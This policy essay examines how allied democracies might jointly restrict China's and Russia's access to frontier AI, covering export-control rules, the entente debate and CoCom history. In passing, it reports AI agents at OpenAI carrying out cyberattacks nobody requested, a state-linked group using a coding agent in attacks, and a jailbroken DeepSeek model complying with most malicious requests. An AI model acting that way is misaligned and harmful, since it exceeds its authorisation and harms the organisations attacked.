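# How Democracies Might Jointly Restrict Adversaries' Access to Advanced AI Research and Products

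## What would be withheld, from whom, and by whom

In a joint restriction of advanced AI, allied states would try to keep their most capable AI systems, and the knowledge needed to build them, from governments they regard as hostile, chiefly those of China and Russia. The main legal tool is the export control, which requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. Western governments have used export controls since the early Cold War, mostly on machines and blueprints. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how the United States extended them to AI in stages, starting with advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. By June 2026, a directive required a licence before any foreigner could use two models from the American developer Anthropic.

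The argument is mostly about frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model does not stay at the frontier for long. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by 2026 a developer could spend under ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A coalition that withholds a model therefore gains a temporary lead, and the value of that lead depends on how long it lasts and what the coalition does with it.

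### The outputs of AI research

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A.X K1, a South Korean model, has 519 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers to run them can use the model without anyone's permission.

Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay with the provider. For example, a translator in Warsaw can paste a contract into a chatbot and get back a translation while the model's weights stay in a Virginia data centre.

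An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. One example is A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom built with support from the South Korean government. The consortium posted the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under a licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A developer can do this without access to a rival's weights. For example, it might put a million programming problems to the rival's hosted model, save the worked answers and train its own model on them.

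| Output | How it crosses a border | Can the state or company recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone sends the files over a network, carries them on a drive or steals them | No. Each copy works without its maker's consent |
| Hosted access | Requests and answers travel; the weights stay put | Yes, for future use. Answers already delivered stay with the user |
| Unpublished methods, such as training code and records of failed experiments | Staff share documents or code, talk to outsiders, or lose files to a thief | No, though the methods lose value as they age |
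| Published papers | Readers everywhere can download them on the day they appear | No |
| Researchers' know-how | People emigrate, advise foreign firms or train foreign colleagues at home | No. A state can limit a person's next job but cannot undo what that person has taught |
| Finished products, such as a coding assistant or a drone with a model on board | Sellers ship them, offer them for download or run them online | Partly. An online service can stop; a device that works offline keeps working |

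Hosted access is the one output that a government can cut off after it has been granted. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its restriction as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". Capabilities can still leak, because a customer who loses access today may have spent the past year distilling the model. Accounts are also a weak barrier. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used ordinary commercial accounts to attack about thirty organisations with the company's coding agent.

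Know-how is harder still to police because it can cross a border without anyone travelling. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so a conversation in a Californian office can require a licence.

Developers already withhold a good deal for commercial reasons. *Research and Development* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models released in 2025, a hand-picked set that is broader than the frontier. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model, and released 80 of the 95 without the training code. Companies intend this secrecy to keep out competitors, but it also shuts out allied universities and governments. A coalition would add political restrictions to these commercial ones, and the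 two need not exclude the same parties.

### How a state or company becomes a designated adversary

A designated adversary is a state, or an entity tied to it, that a government has formally listed for restriction. American practice is a useful guide because it combines tests based on a buyer's country, intended use, name, owners and headquarters.

The country test comes first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts countries into lettered groups. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts China and Russia in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which also include Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS takes the membership of D:5 from the State Department, whose own list prevails if the two differ, so a decision about selling weapons also determines who may buy AI chips.

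Moving a country from one group to another changes the licensing rules for exports to it. In a 2020 rule, BIS moved Yemen from the more favourable Group B to the national security group D:1, and also changed Russia's groups. Exporters could no longer use certain licence exceptions for either country and needed licences for some controlled items that had not required them before.

Other tests depend on the customer as well as the country. BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) broadened controls on certain items going to military users, or for military purposes, in China, Russia or Venezuela. Such a test suits a jet engine part better than a general-purpose AI model, since the same model can be used to draft press releases and to look for software vulnerabilities.

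Governments also restrict companies by name, which raises the question of whether the restrictions cover other companies that the listed ones own. Suppose two Chinese firms on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign parties, each own 30% of a company in Dubai. Commerce's listings have historically applied only to the listed party, as the law firm Fenwick's memo *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains, so they would not cover the Dubai company. The Treasury Department is stricter with its own sanctions, which extend to any entity in which sanctioned parties together own at least a 50% stake.

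Commerce adopted a similar test, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025. The rule counted direct and indirect holdings together, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), so the two stakes of 30% would total 60% and the Dubai company would need the same licences as its owners. Washington suspended the rule after about six weeks as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

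China also designates adversaries. In April 2025 it prohibited exports to 16 US entities of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It later suspended those measures, and its suspension will expire at the same time as the US government's. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended the suspension for two months from 10 November 2026.

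The newest American test is based on where a company is headquartered. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. This applies even if nobody has listed the company by name. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the same rule removed the export classification for model weights. No equivalent standing test therefore covers the models.

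Allied governments do not simply copy these lists. Their own lists are likely to differ because each government lists adversaries under its own statutes, while D:5 rests on American arms embargoes. The existing multilateral export-control bodies cannot supply a common list either, because some adversaries are members. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and both Russia and China belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. When BIS turns those membership rolls into its own country groups, it has to use footnotes to exclude the two countries.

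Allies that follow Washington's lead also risk Washington changing its policy. An ally that had matched the Affiliates Rule in October 2025 would, a month later, have been enforcing a stricter rule than Washington's or rushing to repeal its own version.

Even a single government can treat the same country as both a partner and a risk. The BIS rule of November 2026 lists Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil as places from which chips are unusually likely to be diverted. That same month, Singapore was one of ten signatories to a US-led declaration on protecting AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also among the signatories, so the coalition is only loosely one of democracies.

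### Who makes frontier models, and what the allies supply

The power to withhold advanced AI is very unevenly spread. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. A later count in the online edition of the Stanford HAI chapter gives the United States 59 and China 35. The counts are rough, because a model counts for a country if even one author works at an institution there, and some models count twice, but the ranking is clear. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Companies made 87 of the year's notable models and universities working alone made one, so a government that wants to withhold a frontier model has to act through a firm.

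Computing power is just as concentrated. The United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

China is an odd target for export controls, which work best against a country that cannot make the restricted item itself. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Brookings Institution researcher Chan (2026) described a Chinese effort that runs from chips and computing infrastructure to models and applications. Russia has far less to fall back on at home. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counted only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada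 and Israel. How much exclusion harms Russia will depend largely on what China is willing to share.

Most allies matter for what they contribute to models built elsewhere. Taiwan is the most extreme case. Stanford HAI notes that one company there, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms supply other chipmaking tools. The United States cannot build frontier models without these suppliers, which gives them some leverage over the terms of any joint regime.

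Allies also supply AI researchers and developers. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head, about 110 for every 100,000 inhabitants. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This weakens any coalition plan that depends on talent gathering in America, under American law.

Customers in countries where AI is widely used have a lot to lose from a badly aimed restriction. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, reports that the same study found rates of 63.4% in Singapore, 48.6% in Norway and 47.8% in France.

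Many governments are trying to reduce that exposure. CNAS (2026) found that 67 countries and the European Union were backing "sovereign AI" projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. The projects have not made them much more independent so far. More than three-fifths of the projects CNAS tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of these partnerships involve an American company.

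### Acting alone or together

A restriction is unilateral when one government imposes it under its own law. This is quick but gives allies no say, and the effects can reach far beyond that government's territory. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, quotes the June 2026 directive as covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", so the directive shut out allies along with adversaries. The BIS rule on data centres comes with a warning that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

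Bilateral restriction depends on a bargain between two governments. The United Arab Emirates secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus with American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return. A small state negotiating alone with its chip supplier is unlikely to get the better terms in such a deal, though the Emirates had a lot of money to offer.

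In plurilateral restriction, several governments adopt similar measures, each through its own law. The clearest recent case is the controls on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In BIS's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), the United States set a general policy of denying licences and recognised partner countries that had committed to measures of their own. These arrangements vary a lot in strength. The San Francisco Declaration that Singapore signed creates five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

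The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI. Every restriction described here rests on national law or a political promise, which a government can withdraw without breaking a treaty.

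## The case for joint restriction and the incentive to break it

Without a treaty, a joint restriction lasts only while each government thinks that delaying its adversaries is worth the business its companies lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since 2024 that the delay is worth the loss. Some critics answer that restriction will speed up a dangerous race, and others say it cannot work.

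### The entente proposal

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei called for an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its lead in AI would give it military superiority ("the stick") and benefits to share with countries that supported it ("the carrot"). Each new supporter would leave the adversaries more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark called the plan a delusion.

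Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) set out terms for a coalition that like-minded democracies would found and other countries could join once they met its standards. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and defend each other against AI-enabled attacks. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home.

Amodei has since changed his position on how fast AI should be developed, but not on China's access to chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he asked developers to slow down. He wrote that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he wanted Washington to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export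 controls".

These essays are mostly about hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. *2028* (2026), from his company, Anthropic, goes further, calling for action against distillation and for limits on Chinese access to American models. The case for withholding chips applies only partly to models. A buyer who cannot get chips made by TSMC has few other suppliers, whereas Microsoft found that seven countries, including China, have models in the world's top 200.

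Anthropic also has money at stake. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out that the company competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. That is a reason to test each step of the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

### What a lead would buy

Cybersecurity offers the most concrete case for restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Even a short lead helps, because vulnerabilities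 that defenders patch during it stay patched after it ends. A hospital that spends three months repairing its systems with a new model is safer when attackers get a comparable one.

The military case needs a longer lead. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Three years is longer than the lead Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could lock in, which is 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, offshore computing and distillation. It puts the present lead at "at least several months". Anthropic also argues that a government can deploy a new model capability within weeks. If so, the military value of a lead could disappear within weeks of the adversary catching up.

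Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, doubts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. For example, a country could use a model to design a better drone, but it would still have to build a hundred thousand of them.

Amodei answers that AI can help build better AI. Each generation of models can help design the next, so the leader may pull away until nobody can catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a related belief, that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance, partly drove the Biden administration's efforts to contain China. Whether leads compound is probably the most important crux in the debate. If they do, a few months at the right moment could matter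 more than years in an ordinary technology; otherwise, a few months allow only a round of security patches and some sales.

Even if leads compound, models may be the wrong thing to withhold. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' main advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, which matters more than being a few months ahead in research. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. On this view, a coalition should focus on guarding its chips and worry less about who can use its older models.

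Amodei also fears that AI could make repression easier. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI systems could watch and punish a whole population without human help. Withholding frontier models does little to prevent this in the short run, because Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and communications surveillance in Xinjiang, and an older model can sort intercepted messages well enough. Restriction has a better chance of keeping an autocracy from using AI to dominate other countries. Amodei concedes that democratic governments could use the same tools against their own citizens, and he wants legal limits on those governments too.

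A lead could also give democracies more time for safety work. Amodei argues that democracies cannot simply stop building AI, because authoritarian states would continue. Denying those states chips for a few years, in his view, would let democracies build AI more carefully and still finish first. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to rush releases and make governments reluctant to regulate.

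Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

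This argument is weakest in assuming that the extra time would be used for safety. A lead over China does not ease the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so someone has to make the companies use the time that way. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures. In September President Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Since then, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, and a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. Without binding rules, though, a coalition could gain an extra year and use it to build AI faster.

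### Racing and lost contact

Tegmark objects that the entente would speed up a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race that one side could win, because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He expects a Western push for dominance to provoke a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners on safety. He proposes instead that each country allow AI tools that people can control and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe.

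Tegmark's objection applies more strongly to the 2024 proposal than to the 2026 one, because he was criticizing a plan to scale quickly, and a government can withhold chips or models while slowing its own developers. The remaining disagreement is largely about which danger is worse. People who think humans will probably lose control of AGI will see little point in making sure democracies build it first, while those who think permanent dictatorship is the likelier disaster will accept a good deal of racing to prevent it.

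It is hard to tell whether restriction makes China race harder. As Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the American controls, so the controls did not start its drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have strengthened it. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own labs from buying it, even though it was better than the domestic chips they could get. Alvin Graylin, a technology researcher at Stanford, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, take this as a sign that China is not putting a sprint for AGI above all its other goals. But in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026), they also say that Beijing wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips. A government might do that if it expected Washington to cut it off again.

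*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critique that first ran in the magazine Current Affairs, faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma". One country's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which arms itself in response, and both end up less safe. China's reaction to Amodei's September essay fits the pattern. Its commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony", although the essay was one executive's opinion. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained, fairly, that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

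The two aims may still be compatible. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that confrontation "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly warns that the American approach could upend progress towards a global safety framework. Yet in September 2026, with chip controls still in force, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so restriction has not closed every channel between the two governments. But a hotline requires little of either side, and an agreement to slow development would take far more trust because each government would have to verify what the other was doing.

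Anthropic thinks that talks with China will go best if the United States has a large lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to use the threat of restriction, which he calls "throttling", to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, Salib's treats the restriction as a bargaining chip, so the coalition has to be willing to give it up. A coalition that wants to keep its lead permanently has much less to offer China.

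Restriction would also deprive the coalition of some benefits of scientific exchange. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic makes the industry safer depends on other companies adopting safety techniques once they are published. Suppose an American lab finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. DeepSeek could use the method the following month if the lab published it. If the lab kept it secret, DeepSeek would release its next model without it, and people everywhere would download that model. But research into how models work can also help developers make them more capable, so a rule that freed safety research and blocked everything else would be hard to write.

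The coalition could lose researchers too. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. The American directive of June 2026 excluded people by nationality, so it shut many of Anthropic's engineers out of the company's best models. A rule aimed only at Chinese and Russian nationals would affect fewer people but would still make an American lab a riskier place for a Chinese researcher to build a career.

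### Whether controls can stop the spread

Graylin and Rosenwasser think that exclusion fails to achieve its own goal, and their main evidence is the chip controls. They write that after three years of tightening, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, because the controls forced Chinese developers to build cheaply and then give their models away. They point to OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to the model a user chooses, where Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

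Graylin and Rosenwasser's other main example is the directive of June 2026. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the two models from everyone. The next day the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised borderless access. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. In Japan, the AI lab Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The US government reversed the ban, but Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the lost trust to be hard to regain. They would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

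Not all of this evidence is equally strong. The claim that "None of this was coincidence" may be true of the timing and advertising of the three announcements, but Z.ai must have had its model nearly ready before the ban, because frontier models take a long time to train. The episode therefore shows that alternatives were available and that their makers saw an opening, but not that the ban created those alternatives. The OpenRouter figures measure popularity, and a cheap model can be popular without being the best.

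Nobody knows how fast China would have moved without the chip controls, so a narrowing gap does not prove that they failed. Anthropic attributes China's progress to its talented researchers and to leaks. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent computing power in South-East Asia, and their labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so stopping the leaks could make a large difference. But the leaks are part of how well the controls work, and governments have not stopped them yet.

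Better engineering is a more lasting way around the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, however, the analyst Rasser argues that efficiency and computing power "aren't substitutes at the frontier", where a developer needs both. These positions are largely compatible, because efficiency lets a follower match last year's best models with fewer chips, while advancing the frontier still takes a huge number of them.

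American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that policymakers should expect controls to slow China's progress but not stop it. Amodei would probably agree, since he wrote in his 2024 proposal that even a temporary advantage would be enough. Graylin and Rosenwasser are therefore right that controls cannot stop the spread, but a coalition needs to know how many months controls can delay it and who will bear the cost.

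### How one supplier can undo a joint restriction

An excluded buyer needs only one willing seller. Restrictions therefore delay that buyer only by as long as the best model still on offer lags behind the frontier, however many better models the coalition has withdrawn. Sakana's advertisement shows that the seller can be a company in an allied country.

Governments already faced this problem when they tried to control spyware. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls. Some states never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. When one jurisdiction tightened its controls, vendors moved to another.

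Some invented numbers illustrate the incentives. Suppose a leading country values each month of delay to an adversary at 10, and its ally values each month at 2. Withholding costs the leader 40 in lost sales and the ally 20. The ally's best model is two months behind the leader's, and the best model from outside the coalition is eight months behind.

| Who withholds | Delay | Leader's net gain | Ally's net gain |
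|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 0 | 0 |
| Leader alone | 2 months | 20 − 40 = −20 | 4 |
| Leader and ally | 8 months | 80 − 40 = 40 | 16 − 20 = −4 |
| Leader and ally, with the outside model only 3 months behind | 3 months | 30 − 40 = −10 | 6 − 20 = −14 |

If the leader acts alone, the adversary buys from the ally and is delayed by only two months. The leader gains 20 from the delay and loses 40 in sales. The ally also benefits from the delay and keeps its own sales.

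If both withhold, the adversary has to wait eight months and the leader comes out 40 ahead. But the ally is now 4 worse off than with no restriction, and 8 worse off than if it had let the leader withhold alone. It will join only if the leader pays it at least 8. The leader can afford up to 40, at which point it would do as well by dropping the whole idea. Any payment between 8 and 40 leaves both better off than if the leader had acted alone. (If the leader could convince the ally that it would drop the restriction rather than go it alone, a payment of 4 would be enough.)

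The side payment need not be cash. Amodei's carrot and his offer of free trade in chips among members both qualify. The ally should receive the payment in instalments, because it could otherwise take the full amount and keep selling in secret.

The bargain depends heavily on how far the outside model lags behind the leader's. If the lag is only three months, the leader loses 10 even with the ally's full help, before paying the ally anything. With these numbers, the deal works at six months, when the ally needs 12 and the leader can pay 20, but fails at five, when the ally needs 14 and the leader can pay only 10. Real estimates of the lag are too rough to distinguish five months from six.

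Another supplier can do the same damage. Suppose a third country has a model four months behind the leader's and refuses to join. The delay falls from eight months to four, and the leader's gain falls from 40 to zero, which leaves nothing to compensate the ally with. The number of suppliers the leader can compensate is also limited. If several allies had models two months behind and each wanted 8, the leader could compensate only five of them. With a sixth, the deal would fail even though the first five were willing.

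The value of a restriction also depends on which adversary it targets. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that China may tighten controls on exports of its own most advanced models. Such controls could mean that the best model Russian buyers can get from outside the democracies is further behind, which would make restricting Russia more worthwhile. They would not delay China, since Chinese labs would keep their own models.

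The example omits the sales that an ally can win by defecting. When the leader withdraws from a market, its customers look for another supplier. If the ally won half of the leader's lost sales, staying out would be worth another 20 to it, and the payment it would need to join would rise from 8 to 28. If it won all 40, it would need 48, which is more than the leader can pay.

The example also ends after one round, while real governments deal with each other for decades. A leader can punish a defecting ally later by denying it chips or the next model, and a credible threat to impose a loss of 8 would work as well as a payment of 8. But such threats would cause resentment. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* criticises a Biden-era plan that put countries such as India, Malaysia and Singapore in a second tier for access to chips, although their AI ambitions depended on getting more chips. The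 adversary can also retaliate. Washington suspended one of its own rules partly because of China's controls on rare earths, and a smaller ally would find such pressure harder to withstand.

The table also simplifies by treating the leader as a single actor. Companies that can lobby bear the lost sales, while the benefits of delay are spread across the whole public. In January 2026, Washington made it possible again for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, just as Congress was growing more interested in restricting remote access to advanced computing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the two developments sent mixed signals about U.S. goals. An ally that gives up its own sales has to trust that the leader will not resume selling a year later.

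## Earlier allied controls, from CoCom to chipmaking equipment

The United States has paid allies to join a restriction before. From 1950 to 1994, it worked with allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom's successor is much weaker, so since 2022 the United States has worked directly with the few countries that make chipmaking machines.

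### How CoCom worked

*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. Its founders settled the terms in secret in November 1949, and OTA doubted that anyone had ever written them down. CoCom opened in Paris in January 1950 with seven countries and had 15 members by 1953, including West Germany and Japan. None had a legal duty to attend meetings or follow decisions. Secrecy helped hold the group together, since some governments might have had to leave if CoCom had become a public issue at home.

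Members agreed on three lists, one each for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. They argued most about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members promised not to sell goods in the top grade to communist countries without the committee's permission. They could sell goods in the middle grade up to a set quantity. Goods in the bottom grade needed no permission, but the seller's government had to monitor how the buyer used them and report the sale. Each government applied the lists through its own export law.

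The lists grew and shrank as politics changed. By one count that OTA cites, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. Members cut it from 265 items to 170 over a few months in 1954, and to 118 by mid-1958. Tension with Moscow had eased by then, and European governments wanted more trade with the East.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception. Suppose a French firm wanted to sell a computer to a Polish weather service in 1977. The French delegate would take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, the other members would have 18 days to answer (with extensions), and a single objection would block the sale. Members rejected only 31 of the 1,087 requests they considered that year, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. These figures understate the disagreement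 within CoCom, because governments withdrew another 44 requests and never submitted the most awkward cases.

The United States was the strictest member, but it also made about half of the requests for exceptions, largely because its firms led the world in computers. It was the slowest to answer other countries' requests, and some foreign businessmen suspected it of holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials complained that members blocked others' sales of products they could not yet make themselves. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how Washington also used exceptions to keep Britain's cooperation, letting it sell its slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones.

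CoCom could not punish anyone, so enforcement depended on national customs officers, police and courts. It had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000 (Wrubel, 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*). One safeguard was a certificate in which the buyer's government confirmed that the goods would arrive and that nobody would re-export them without its approval. A government could still ignore the committee. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed because French machines were available. CoCom turned the request down because France had never admitted selling any, so the American company lost the sale even though the Soviet Union already had the French machines.

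In OTA's view, American economic power held the group together in its early years. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act, an American law of 1951, threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. The United States never carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. CoCom nevertheless lasted for almost four more decades, so aid cannot have been the only reason members stayed. German officials told OTA that CoCom stopped the export of strategic technology. Japan could use CoCom's list as an excuse when Moscow or Beijing pressed it to sell something with obvious military value.

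### The dispute over China

China's entry into the Korean War led the allies to create a separate committee, ChinCom, with stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) calls these extra restrictions the "China Differential". They made some sense while Chinese troops were fighting American and British troops. After the armistice of 1953, Britain and Japan wanted their Chinese markets back, and British officials argued that China could get the restricted goods through the Soviet Union anyway.

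In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same export rules to China as to the Soviet Union, and other members soon followed. The United States kept its near-total embargo on trade with China until the early 1970s, while its allies sold China goods that American firms could not. The unanimity rule let the United States veto exceptions, but did not let it force allies to keep enforcing restrictions they no longer supported.

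The United States later came to treat China more leniently than the Soviet Union. By 1979 West German officials feared that a new differential in China's favour could break up CoCom, and in 1983 Washington moved China to a more lenient group in its own export rules. Today's coalition also has to consider both China and Russia, which may share what they buy.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

CoCom's most notorious leak began after John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow, helped the Soviet Union learn that Americans could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviets then looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. In 1980, Wrubel writes, a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian defence company,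 agreed to provide computer controllers and software.

The main deal, made in 1981, was for four milling machines, which shape metal with a rotating cutter. They were valuable because they could control many axes of movement at once, which helps in shaping propeller blades that curve in several directions. CoCom members were not supposed to sell machines with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc, and these had nine. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the four cost $17.4 million, and each stood two storeys high and weighed more than 220 tonnes.

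The sellers told their governments that the machines had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad. Nobody at Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) questioned the application, and the machines went to a shipyard. Toshiba Machine then sold four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million, calling them drilling machines, and MITI approved those too. Some employees later justified the sales by saying they thought other countries were also breaking the rules, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987.

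Accounts differ on how the sales were discovered. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal them unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. No licensing officer or customs inspector found the fraud in either account, and by the end of 1985 at least two of the machines had been in the shipyard for two years.

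The story became public in April 1987. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and banned C. Itoh, the trading house that brokered the deal, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. The parent company's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager with giving false information. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company for three years.

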